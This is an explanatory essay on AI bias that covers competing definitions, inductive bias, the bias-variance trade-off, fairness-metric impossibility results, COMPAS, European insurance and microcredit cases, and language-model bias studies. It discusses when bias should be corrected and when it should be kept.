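# When to Correct and When to Keep Biases in AI Outputs

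## What bias means and why some of it cannot be removed

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a departure from some standard of symmetry, such as the standard that a system should treat men and women alike. Researchers have found it in programs that score job applicants and defendants, in face recognition, in image generators and in the large language models behind chatbots. Much of their work aims to remove it. Some biases are useful, though, and a few kinds cannot be removed without breaking the system.

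A translation program makes every nurse a woman and every doctor a man when the original sentence doesn't specify their sex. Another program ranks emergency department patients so that someone with chest pain goes ahead of someone with a sprained wrist. Both systematically treat people unequally, but hardly anyone would want the second to stop. Saying exactly what separates them is harder than it looks, partly because people use the word "bias" in several senses.

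### Four definitions

In everyday use, a bias is a systematic error. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) collects examples of this usage, including a 2024 review that defines bias as systematic error with unfair results. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the truth in the same direction on average, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy. This definition does not fit an important case in AI, where the data are accurate but the facts they record are unjust. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) discusses this as historical bias. A bank's records of its past loan decisions may contain no mistakes, but a model that learns from them will still repeat whatever discrimination went into those decisions.

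Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias more broadly, as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or something else. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the American job figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the population at large. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on how the numbers came about and what the distribution of jobs ought to be, which the percentages alone can't establish. The definition is useful because it requires anyone who alleges bias to name the standard. Danks and London call the bare accusation "uninformative". But the definition is too broad. As Waters and Honenberger point out, every crime deviates from a legal standard, yet people don't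 call crimes such as burglary biases.

Under the same definition, designers cannot avoid one kind of bias. If gender helps predict some outcome but the law forbids its use, a model deviates from the legal standard by using gender and from the statistical standard by ignoring it. Danks and London conclude that the meaning of "unbiased" is no longer clear in such cases.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) instead defines bias by behaviour. Its 2022 technical report on bias in AI describes it as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. By this definition every classifier is biased, as Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) accept in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics*. A program that sorts offenders into likely and unlikely reoffenders, for example, has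 to treat them differently to work. Barr and colleagues therefore separate desired bias from unwanted bias and, like the standards bodies, discuss injustice as a matter of fairness. The ISO definition leaves out errors that affect everyone equally. A statistician would call a scale biased if it added two kilos to every customer's weight, even though it treats no one differently.

The fourth definition comes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) starts close to Danks and London, with systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, and then observes that the typical cases are failures to treat like cases alike. An example from a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* shows why that observation matters. A basketball referee misunderstands one rule and always penalises the attacker for a collision that was the defender's fault, whichever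 team is attacking. He is biased by the first half of Kelly's account, because he departs from the rules systematically, but most people would call him incompetent. Kelly's observation fits the more natural verdict that he is not biased, since he treats the two teams alike.

Waters and Honenberger keep the symmetry half and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". This covers the loaded coin, the translator and the triage program, and also the bathroom scale, whose errors all fall on one side of the truth. But the definition depends heavily on what counts as "contextually relevant". The referee does favour defenders over attackers, so anyone who cared about that symmetry could still call him biased.

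This last definition is the most useful of the four for someone deciding what to do about a bias, because it separates the broken symmetry from the question of whether it is objectionable. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, give the example of a die that favours six. A gambler who slips it into a game is cheating, but a class that uses the same die after its teacher has promised better marks for rolling sixes by any method has found a clever solution. To decide whether a given asymmetry is objectionable, Waters and Honenberger look for inaccuracy, unfairness or a breach of sound procedure.

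Philosophers still argue over whether the word "bias" has a neutral sense. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, is suspicious of the idea, while Kelly defends the neutral uses in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). The dispute makes little practical difference, because the reasons for keeping the triage ranking are the same whether or not we call it a bias.

Most technical researchers have not entered the argument. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on social bias in AI, published over ten years at four leading venues. Of these, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Sixty-one of the 155 gave an example instead, and the other 94 gave only a formula, so bias meant whatever the formula measured. Ghosh and Wilson also say that the papers treat bias as something bad to be removed, but they have less evidence for this. They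 found the negative sense explicit in only 32 cases and inferred the rest from the number of papers that attempt "debiasing", which means changing data, training, prompts or outputs to reduce a bias. They screened only the first 250 search results for two of the venues, so the percentages describe a sample.

A model that offers flu vaccine first to older adults and young children discriminates by age, but an age-blind rule would leave the people at greatest risk waiting. The literature covers gender far more than race or ethnicity, with gender appearing in 151 of the 189 papers and race or ethnicity in 57. Only 20 papers include recommendations for using their findings in real systems.

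### Why learning needs a bias

Better definitions would not remove every bias, for a reason the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave in 1980. Suppose a program has to learn from examples which patients need urgent care. It receives four yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as whether there is fever or chest pain, so there are sixteen possible kinds of patient. If the examples give the right answer for ten of them, the other six could each be urgent or not, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules agree with all the examples.

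For each of the six unseen kinds, 32 of the 64 rules classify it as urgent and 32 do not. The examples cannot break the tie, because all 64 rules fit them equally well, so the program needs another basis for choosing. Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Researchers now call this "inductive bias" to distinguish it from other senses of the word. The basis might be a preference for simple rules, medical knowledge, or information about where the examples came from. A program without any such bias could only classify the ten cases it had already seen. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares such a program to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that starves between two identical bales of hay.

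Engineers build the preference in by limiting the family of rules that a program may search, for instance to straight lines. Hellström and colleagues describe the trade-off in choosing how large that family should be. If it is too large, the program fits the noise in its examples and does badly on new cases (overfitting). If it is too small, the program fits neither its examples nor new cases (underfitting).

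Johnson finds the same thing in human eyesight. The flat image on the retina is compatible with many three-dimensional scenes, and the visual system settles on one by assuming that light comes from above. This assumption nearly always works for creatures that live under the sun, though shading in a drawing can make flat circles look like bumps. In the deep sea, where light may come from below, the opposite assumption would work better. Johnson generalises from such cases and treats bias, in both people and algorithms, as whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. Kelly denies that many standard examples of bias work this way. An admissions officer who disregards a woman's excellent mathematics grades, for example, is not filling a gap in the evidence.

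Mitchell's argument is sound, but it shows only that a learner needs some preference and doesn't support any particular one. Waters and Honenberger note that at least one rule that fits the examples will get every new case wrong. Of the 64 rules that fit the examples here, exactly one gets all six unseen kinds wrong and exactly one gets them all right, and choosing either requires a bias in Mitchell's sense. If a company responds to a complaint about its hiring software by saying that all learning involves bias, it hasn't addressed the complaint, which is about a particular bias.

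### When more bias means less error

Statisticians use the word more narrowly, and in their sense adding bias can make a model more accurate. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and asking every version for the same prediction. Bias is the distance between the average of those predictions and the truth. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. The expected squared error is then

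error = bias² + variance

if one leaves aside random noise in the outcome itself, which no model can predict. Say the true waiting time at a clinic is 20 minutes. One method gives predictions that average exactly 20 and have a variance of 9, so its error is 0 + 9 = 9. Another method averages 22, two minutes too high, with a variance of 1, and its error is 4 + 1 = 5. The second method is off in a predictable direction and still comes closer on the whole.

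Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat described this trade-off in 1992, and developers routinely make it. They discard extreme data points, stop training early or give a model fewer adjustable terms, accepting some bias in return for less scatter. According to Waters and Honenberger, this tends to help when data are few or noisy, or when the model will be used in conditions unlike those of its training.

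A bias helps only if it is the right kind and the right size. If the second method ran four minutes too high, with its variance still at 1, its error would be 17. The bias also stops helping once a better option is available, such as more data. The variance of a simple average is inversely proportional to the sample size, so with four times the data, the unbiased method's error would fall to 2.25 and the biased method's only to 4.25. Barr and colleagues note that a model that minimises average error fits the most typical members of a population, so a gain on average can hide a loss for a small group.

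### Where language models get their biases

Large language models acquire their preferences in two stages. In the first, pre-training, developers train a model only to predict naturally occurring text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose that in the training text, "she" follows "the nurse said that" 90% of the time and "he" follows it the other 10%. On the usual measure of prediction error, a model that gives "she" a probability of 90% has an average error of 0.47 bits per pronoun, while a model that gives each pronoun 50% has an error of one bit. Training therefore pushes the model towards the 90% guess. That guess is accurate about the text, but the text may overstate the share of nurses who are women.

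The same pressure makes the model competent. Waters and Honenberger describe its internal machinery as a record of which words tend to occur together, and it could not produce readable sentences if it treated all word combinations as equally likely. Emory and Grossman give the example of autocorrect, which is useful only because it favours "the" over "teh". But the web text that developers collect also over-represents some languages, cultures and points of view, and the model learns this imbalance along with the grammar.

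In post-training, the second stage, developers train the model further to follow instructions and human norms, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This can weaken stereotypes from pre-training, although Waters and Honenberger report that such associations sometimes resurface after years of effort. Post-training also adds biases. Some are deliberate, like a preference for true answers over false ones. Others come from the raters' tastes or the programmers' values.

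The standard changes between the two stages. A nine-to-one split in pronouns can be correct when a model is predicting text but wrong when an assistant is drafting job advertisements. Training the assistant to ignore groups altogether would also be a mistake, because some tasks require difference awareness, the ability to distinguish between groups where the distinction is warranted.

### Three fairness measures that cannot all hold

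It would be convenient if statistics could say which systems are fair. A fairness measure is a statistical test of equality between groups, and there are three main kinds:

- Equal selection rates: the system picks the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the system misses the same share of true cases in each group, and raises false alarms about the same share of everyone else.
- Equally reliable predictions: when the system flags someone, the flag is right equally often in each group.

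An imperfect system cannot meet all of these demands if the condition is more common in one group than in the other, even though each sounds reasonable.

A hypothetical hospital program flags patients for a disease in two groups. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second have the disease. In both groups, the program catches 80% of cases, and 80% of the patients it flags have the disease.

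| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| All flags | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms | 10 of 50 healthy (20%) | 4 of 80 healthy (5%) |

Nobody designed the gap between 20% and 5%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind it:

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

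Here p is the share of the group with the disease, v the share of flags that are correct, and c the share of true cases that the program catches. With v and c both at 0.8, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 in both groups. The first factor is the odds of having the disease, which are 1 in the first group and 1/4 in the second. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be four times as high in the first group as in the second.

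Attempts to remove this inequality create another. Raising the false-alarm rate in the second group to 20% makes the program flag 16 sick people and 16 healthy ones there. A flag is then right only half the time in that group, compared with 80% of the time in the other. Equal selection rates, with 35 flags in each group, would leave at least 15 sick people in the first group unflagged and flag at least 15 healthy people in the second. Even a perfect predictor, which would flag 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, fails the test of equal selection. *The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) treats this kind of failure as a useful but weak criterion for judging a measure. One reason to call it weak is that the difference in true rates may itself be unjust.

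The conflict remains when a system outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, as many do. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) sets out three requirements. The first is calibration, meaning that about 30% of the people in each group who score 30% should have the condition being predicted, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who have the condition should receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same should hold for people who do not have it.

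A few lines of algebra show the conflict. Let y be the average score of the sick and x the average score of the healthy, with each average the same in both groups. Calibration implies that the scores within a group add up to its number of true cases. For the first group, that gives 50x + 50y = 50, or x = 1 − y. For the second, it gives 80x + 20y = 20, or 4x = 1 − y. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means prediction is perfect, with every sick person scoring 100% and every healthy person scoring zero. The only other exception is when the two groups have equal true rates, because the two equations are then the same.

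Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a system can even nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' true rates are nearly equal. The result applies to a panel of doctors as well as to a program. Camp (2025) extends it in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, showing that under certain assumptions about how risk is distributed, groups with different outcome rates must differ in selection rates, error rates and the reliability of predictions all at once.

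A dispute over COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, had made the question urgent. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Later analyses found the scores equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, Chouldechova's equation shows that a tool with equally reliable flags and equal miss rates would produce about 1.6 times as high a false-alarm rate for Black defendants. Some gap was unavoidable for a tool with equally reliable flags, but its size also depends on the share of reoffenders the tool misses in each group. The calculation also relies on recorded rates that count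 a new arrest as reoffending, and Hellström and colleagues warn that arrest counts are unfairly high where more police are present.

The proofs don't establish which measure to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. Waters and Honenberger would choose the measure according to its use. They suggest equal selection rates for a benefit that should reach people regardless of their characteristics, such as stimulus payments in a recession, and equally reliable predictions for advertising, where a wrong guess does little harm. Where mistakes do serious damage, as in pre-trial release or suicide prevention, they focus on error rates. In the hospital example, a patient whose case is missed may die, while a false alarm means an afternoon of tests. This is a reason to prioritize catching the same 80% of true cases in both groups, and to accept that healthy people in the first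 group will have unnecessary tests four times as often as those in the second.

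## Finding out what is wrong with a particular bias

Measuring a gap between two groups is usually easier than saying what is wrong with it. *AI biases as asymmetries* proposes asking whether the bias makes the system inaccurate about something it should represent, treats people unfairly, or breaks a valid rule of reasoning or procedure. Waters and Honenberger think that an unacceptable bias almost always does at least one of these things. But a bias that does one of them may still be acceptable, because all models contain some error, and even an unfair system may be worth keeping if it benefits the people who are worst off and nobody can build a fairer one.

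### Inaccurate, unfair or badly reasoned

Amazon once tested a recruiting program that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club", because it had learned from a hiring record that favoured men. Waters and Honenberger count this as an inaccuracy about who was qualified, as well as an injustice to women. But the same program may have been accurate about whom Amazon used to hire. Judging its accuracy therefore requires first specifying what its output is supposed to represent.

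Unequal treatment is not always unfair, as the triage program showed. Unfairness also often accompanies inaccuracy. If a company trains a model of shoppers' tastes on data that misrepresent women, the model will be wrong about women and serve them worse than men. More accurate data would fix both faults, but it would not help when a model learns from a bank's accurate record of discriminatory lending. This difference in remedy is the main practical reason for asking the questions separately.

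Breaches of procedure can be harder to spot. Waters and Honenberger imagine a food charity whose rule is to rank requests by severity of need and then by distance from its warehouse. Reviewers find that the charity had put requests from some places at the bottom of the list, however severe the need. The charity has broken its own rule, and probably a principle of equal treatment too.

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) report a purer case in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. They gave six language models pairs of candidates with identical qualifications, and when the models had to pick one, all six favoured whichever candidate came first in the prompt. If the order is random, this bias doesn't hurt any particular group or misdescribe anyone, but position in a list is a silly reason to hire someone. Not every departure from ideal reasoning is a fault, however. Someone who judges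 an emergency by the examples that come to mind most easily is ignoring the rules of probability, but may well decide faster and do more good.

Waters and Honenberger then sort biases into three groups:

- Necessary: the preferences without which a program cannot learn, and the failure to meet at least one fairness measure when the measures conflict.
- Usually good: biases that match a real asymmetry in the world, that reduce noise in predictions, or that express a preference people have adopted, such as making up for earlier unfairness.
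- Usually bad: biases that distort the facts, treat people unfairly or damage something else of value, such as efficiency or public trust.

They recommend keeping or even strengthening good biases, as long as this doesn't create a worse problem. Developers can remove a bad bias, soften its effects, or accept it if every alternative is worse.

The word "usually" matters here because one bias can belong to two groups. A model that reproduces a prejudiced loan officer's decisions matches a real asymmetry and treats people unfairly. A firm's preference for applicants who play golf is also a preference that people have adopted. The sorting is a useful reminder that several kinds of bias deserve protection, but disputed cases still have to be checked against the three questions.

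### Keeping an accurate bias out of decisions

When a bias is accurate but would lead to unfair decisions, Waters and Honenberger advise developers to keep it in the model's picture of the world and "quarantine" it from actions. Suppose a clinic's model correctly predicts that patients from a poor district miss more appointments. The clinic could double-book those patients, who would then wait longer when they did turn up, or it could use the same prediction to offer them transport. It has this choice because a person decides how to act on the prediction.

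If a manager asks a chatbot which of two applicants is the better fit for a job, the answer might be a forecast of whom the firm would hire, a judgement about whom it ought to hire, or a mix of both. Bhargava and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish the forecast from the judgement. They wrote 697 scenarios in six areas, including hiring, housing and criminal justice, each describing two people with the same qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. The models had to say who was likely to get the better outcome and, in a separate prompt, who should get it.

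The researchers scored each model by how much more often it treated the two people equally when recommending than when forecasting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52, so both largely separated the two tasks. GPT-5.5 hardly separated them. In one scenario, two people competed for an interview for a technician's job. Opus predicted that the privileged candidate would get it, citing documented discrimination, but recommended the other candidate. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in both tasks.

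These results show that the separation is possible, at least when the user spells out which question is meant, but it is fragile. In a simplified version of the prompt, removing a single word could shift a model's average score by as much as 0.46 and change the ranking of the models. A high score also doesn't show that a model is fair. Opus changed its answer between the two questions, but when the prompt told it to select one of the equally qualified people, it still chose by race. Once the researchers averaged out the effect of order, all six models leaned towards the marginalised candidate in these forced choices. Bhargava and colleagues aim for equal treatment but acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action might prefer the lean.

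The experiment used two prompts, but the manager in the example sends only one. A chatbot can answer in two parts, first saying that the firm's record suggests it would choose the first applicant, and then that nothing in the applications justifies the choice. A ranking, a single score or a picture can't include both parts, so the quarantine fails unless the designer adds a second output or someone reviews the first before anyone acts on it. Without either of these, the designer has to decide which job the output is for.

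### The world as it is and as it should be

Hellström and colleagues describe the decision to keep or correct a bias as a choice between modelling "the world as it is" and "the world as it should be". A loan applicant who wants to know her chances needs a model that includes the bank's prejudices, since those affect the outcome, while a loan officer who wants advice on whom to approve needs a model without them.

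Some of the usual tests for bias do not distinguish between these two models. Suppose a bank approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women with equally good finances. A model that reproduced all 200 decisions would pass any test of equal error rates, because such a test treats the bank's decisions as the correct answers and the model would make no errors for either sex. In Hellström and colleagues' terms, the model is neither more nor less biased than the real world. A test of equal selection rates would reveal the problem, because it is based on the ideal that the groups should fare alike. That ideal is sometimes wrong. For instance, Hellström and colleagues doubt that anyone would want to equalise arrest rates for violent crime between men and women.

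Many prompts don't specify either world. In 2018, women led about 5% of the 500 largest American companies, and an image search for "CEO" returned mostly men. Google has since reportedly changed its search to show more women. Someone who types "CEO" may want to know what chief executives look like or may just need a picture for a slide, and the query doesn't show which.

People who design bias tests have the same difficulty. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) sorts the tests in 37 papers by whether they check facts, check values or only measure associations between groups and traits. Several were hard to classify. One measured how likely a model was to produce a stereotyped sentence without any context, and a high probability might simply reflect how the world is. The researchers concede that reasonable people could have classified some of the tests differently. A developer who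 adjusts a model to score better on such a test may be making it fairer or less accurate, and can't tell which from the score.

A model's training decides what the prompt leaves open. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 pairs of models, each a pre-trained model and its post-trained version, to predict 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. For each decision, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, for example "accept" and "reject", with what the person did. The pre-trained version predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

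The researchers attribute this to post-training rewarding behaviour people approve of, whereas real players bluff and retaliate. Explicitly telling the models to predict what a human would do did not help much in the bargaining and negotiation games, where the pre-trained versions still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons. Post-trained models did better on one-round games, by about four to one, and on choices between lotteries.

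The study gives good evidence that post-training can damage a model's picture of how people behave, but its evidence that moral approval is the cause is weaker than the title suggests. In the one-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium of game theory, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. This is a different kind of norm from kindness or fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other.

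### Insurance and microcredit

The choice between the two worlds seems to depend partly on what the user needs. In *In praise of AI bias*, an essay on the European Union's AI legislation, Scandizzo (2024) argues that it is also a matter of politics. Scandizzo, who heads internal modelling at the European Investment Bank, compares two cases in which sex predicts financial risk.

The first case began when a Belgian consumer organisation, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged a law that let life insurers charge men and women different prices. A 2004 European directive required equal pricing but let countries exempt insurers if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Such statistics were easy to find, because women live longer than men on average and men cause more of the serious road accidents. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and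 Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption, effective 21 December 2012.

The second case is microcredit, very small loans made to poor people, mostly in developing countries. D'Espallier, Guérin and Mersland's *Gender bias in microfinance* found that 42% of 379 lenders in 73 countries declared a conscious bias towards women. The usual commercial reason for this bias is that women repay more reliably.

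Scandizzo argues that because sex is a relevant predictor in both insurance and microcredit, statistics can't explain why using it is unlawful in the first and normal in the second. The difference is that people decided to prioritize equal treatment in insurance and reaching the poor efficiently in microcredit. Scandizzo concludes that "unbiased" describes a result that matches a state of the world "we have collectively identified as desirable", rather than a neutral or technically correct procedure. Scandizzo even suggests that the insurance rule may have introduced a gender bias, since it makes insurers ignore a real difference in risk.

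The premise about repayment is shaky, which complicates the comparison. *Women and Repayment in Microfinance* (D'Espallier, Guérin and Mersland, 2011) found, across 350 lenders in 70 countries, that those with a larger share of women had fewer overdue loans and wrote off less debt, after allowing for other differences between lenders. But the simple correlation with overdue loans was only −0.02, and figures for whole lenders can't show that an individual woman repays better than an individual man in the same village. The paper also reports earlier studies with conflicting results. In one from Bangladesh, 15.3% of male borrowers and 1.3% of female borrowers had trouble repaying, while several later studies found no difference once they allowed for other factors.

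Newer findings are also mixed. Khanchel, Bentaleb and Khiari (2025), in *Loan repayment and female borrowers in African microfinance institutions*, found that lending to women improved repayment at 120 African lenders. Disli, Jalaly and Weill (2026), in *Do Women Make Better Borrowers and Loan Officers?*, found that women's loans performed worse than men's in Afghanistan, which they attribute to barriers such as restricted movement and poor access to education. A lender that applied the global average in Afghanistan would therefore have a bias that is inaccurate as well as debatable.

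The two practices also differ morally. Microlenders also favour women to give them more independence and because women tend to spend more of their income on their families, so the preference is partly meant to help a group that had little access to credit. Pricing insurance by sex had no such aim. But some critics say that microlenders exploit women's "discipline and docility", and several studies have found that men in the household sometimes control the money, which leaves the woman with the debt. The preference isn't especially profitable either. D'Espallier and colleagues found that the higher cost of making smaller loans cancelled out the gains from better repayment.

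Scandizzo's central point still holds despite these complications. Data on life expectancy can't establish whether insurers should be allowed to use sex to set prices. But a society's priorities don't necessarily settle the question either, because they can be unjust.

One example is the insurance case, *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, in which Advocate General Kokott (2010) gave the court a non-binding opinion. She accepted that European legislators have wide discretion over political and social choices, but added that this discretion "is not boundless". They could not, for instance, let health insurers set premiums by skin colour on the ground that the risk of skin cancer varies with it. She considered sex comparable, since people are born with it and have no influence over it.

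She also questioned what the statistics were measuring, since how long someone lives depends heavily on work, diet, drug use, exercise and social conditions. Insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" for these factors because it was easy to record, and Kokott did not think convenience could justify direct discrimination. In terms of the three questions, the prices were accurate about men and women as groups but unfair to careful male drivers who paid for other men's accidents. Kokott recognised that charging both sexes the same would make one of them pay more than before.

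The exemption was itself a collective decision. The European Commission had left it out of its first proposal, and the member states' ministers added it. The Court of Justice of the European Union overruled them, partly on the basis of fundamental rights and partly on the narrower ground that an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's own purpose of equal pricing.

If a country's voters, parliament and constitution all approved of charging people by skin colour, the practice would still be a bias that someone ought to correct. Scandizzo's general claim therefore fails even if a charter of rights counts as a more lasting kind of collective priority, as it does in European law. Democratic procedures can settle who has the authority to decide, which matters a good deal when a private company would otherwise decide alone, but whether the decision is right has to be argued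 on moral grounds.

### A dilemma about language models

In insurance, legislators could simply forbid the use of sex. A language model is harder to deal with, because its biases are bound up with its knowledge of how people use words. Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, argue that this leaves developers with a choice between two losses. Their argument has five premises:

1. Language models learn from text that people have produced, and some of that text is sexist or racist.
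2. A model that accurately captures how people use words will therefore capture sexist and racist associations.
3. This accuracy is useful, both for practical tasks and for exposing prejudice.
4. Outputs that contain the associations can spread them.
5. Removing the associations makes the model less accurate about how people use words.

If all five are true, a developer must choose between losing useful knowledge by removing the bias and risking the spread of prejudice by leaving it in. This dilemma arises only when an output is objectionable because it is accurate, since there is no reason to keep an output that is simply wrong.

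The standard evidence for the second premise comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Arithmetic on these lists can complete analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". In 2016, researchers at Boston University and Microsoft found that the same arithmetic also gave "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". But analogies are a poor test, because some versions don't allow the program to return a word that is already in the question, so it could never have answered that man is to programmer as woman is to programmer. The association between women and housework may well be in the text, but this example is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

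The fourth premise describes a loop. A limited number of people write the prejudiced text, but the model's outputs reach many more people. Repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim and repeat it in their own writing, which later models train on.

The fifth premise is the weakest. The 2016 researchers said that their method for removing gender bias preserved the embeddings' useful properties, but later work found that it had mostly hidden the bias rather than removed it. Deery and Bailey reasonably take this as a sign that the bias is hard to remove. They also argue that removing it would make models worse at tasks such as classifying text, but they don't measure the loss, and a small loss would make the dilemma less serious.

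Other critics dispute that the models are accurate. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in 2021 that the web text used for training leaves out many marginalised people and over-represents racist and misogynistic voices. If so, the models don't reflect language in general, and accuracy is no reason to leave their biases alone. Deery and Bailey reply that a model could still be accurate about the language of the sites it learned from. They add that even a model trained on everything that everyone has ever said would associate "nurse" with "she" if people talk that way. The reply is correct, but no real model is trained on everything people have said, so a developer still has to check whether a bias reflects how people in general speak before defending it as accurate.

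The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected that Bender and Gebru assume a good model reflects the world as they think it should be. Goldberg considers reflecting language as people use it at least as valid an aim. The objection is a fair demand for openness about values, but it doesn't show which aim suits a particular product.

The word "accurate" can also be ambiguous. Deery and Bailey gave Google Translate two Turkish sentences that meant "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse." Turkish uses one pronoun for both sexes, and Google Translate rendered the second sentence as "She is a nurse." They describe the "she" as a wrong translation that is still accurate about people's use of language. But a user wants to know about John's brother. For that purpose, the output is inaccurate and biased, and correcting it has no downside. Many apparent dilemmas disappear once someone asks what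 the output is supposed to be accurate about.

Deery and Bailey prefer to leave the model unchanged and control its output, with a different rule for each use. A speech recogniser has to transcribe a politician's sexist remark, because viewers who rely on captions need to know what the politician said. A translator has little more freedom. A photo captioner has some, since many captions fit any picture, and it should never label a woman on a kiteboard "a disobedient wife". A chatbot has the most freedom, and it should not say that wives ought to obey their husbands like slaves, though it may report that a particular philosopher thought so.

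This advice makes the dilemma much less serious, because a model can know about a prejudice without expressing it. The results from Bhargava and colleagues suggest that some models now do this fairly well, at least when the question is clear. The results from Shapira and colleagues are a warning that training a model to behave well can still make it worse at predicting how people behave, even when someone asks for such a prediction.

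The image search for "CEO" is harder, since a page of photographs can't both match the real share of women among CEOs and show a higher one. Deery and Bailey worry that showing more women hides a disparity that campaigners could use as evidence, though they doubt that search results were accurate in the first place. The loss seems small, because anyone who wants to prove that few women run large companies can cite the 5% figure, which is much better evidence than a count of faces on a results page.

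## Deciding when groups should be treated differently

Advocate General Kokott objected to insurers using sex as a stand-in for how people drive, eat and work. Sometimes, though, group membership is itself the relevant fact, as when a synagogue wants a Jewish director or a user asks which of two countries has more Christians. Formal equality, the rule that group membership should make no difference to a decision, leads to the wrong answer in both cases. It is harder to say which other cases are like them.

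### Five reasons for treating groups differently

The simplest reason to treat groups differently is that people need different things. An exam board gives a blind candidate the questions in Braille because that candidate couldn't read the printed sheet everyone else gets. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that designers of fair systems often miss such differences because they measure and correct racism, sexism, ableism and ageism in the same way. For example, a company that checks its face scanner for equal error rates by race could repeat the check for disability and miss that wheelchair users can't reach the camera.

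But people in the same group can have different needs. Many 80-year-olds are fitter than many 50-year-olds, and if a designer can ask about fitness directly, using age as well may only add mistakes. Group membership is more useful when direct information is missing, or is less reliable for one group than for another. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* cites medical research by Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson in which models that ignored race could be worse at correcting for racial disparities than models that used it.

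There are also factual differences between groups, and a system should report them when someone asks. In January 2025 a user asked Google's Gemini for actors to play the last emperor of China, telling it not to rely on stereotypes, and Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* treats this as a failure to recognise a relevant difference. But casting is not only a question of fact, since directors sometimes deliberately cast against a historical figure's ethnicity, as in the musical *Hamilton*. *BioPro* (2025) proposes a clearer rule for image generators and captioning programs: reduce gender bias when the input leaves gender open, and keep to the stated gender when the input specifies it.

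A true statement about a group is often a poor reason to treat one of its members a particular way. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) therefore tests models separately on factual questions, such as which group has the highest crime rate in the United States, and on everyday scenarios that call for fairness. It also derives a mathematical trade-off between its measures of factuality and fairness. Even the factual questions need care if the figures come from arrests, as they did in the COMPAS dispute.

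The law treats some groups differently. In 2024, American conscription law applied to men but not women, and a shop that banned headwear could turn away an applicant in a baseball cap but might have to accommodate one in a hijab. A chatbot that tells users otherwise is misinforming them. UN treaties also permit some unequal treatment under certain conditions. But a legal distinction isn't necessarily just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view that antidiscrimination law is meant to prevent harm or pursue other public policies, not to mirror ordinary morality. If so, a model should describe legal exceptions accurately, but they don't determine what it should recommend.

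The same words can also do unequal harm. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* gives the example of calling someone a terrorist, which may hurt a Muslim more than a girl because it repeats a stereotype about Muslims. This matters to content moderators, who often have to decide whether to remove a post, how urgently to escalate it, and how much human attention to give it. But it is hard to decide which groups are vulnerable. Christians are a majority in Texas and a small minority in Pakistan, so a ranking of insults that suits one place may be badly wrong in the other. A general ranking also ignores individual differences, since an insult that does little harm to most members of a group may deeply hurt one of them.

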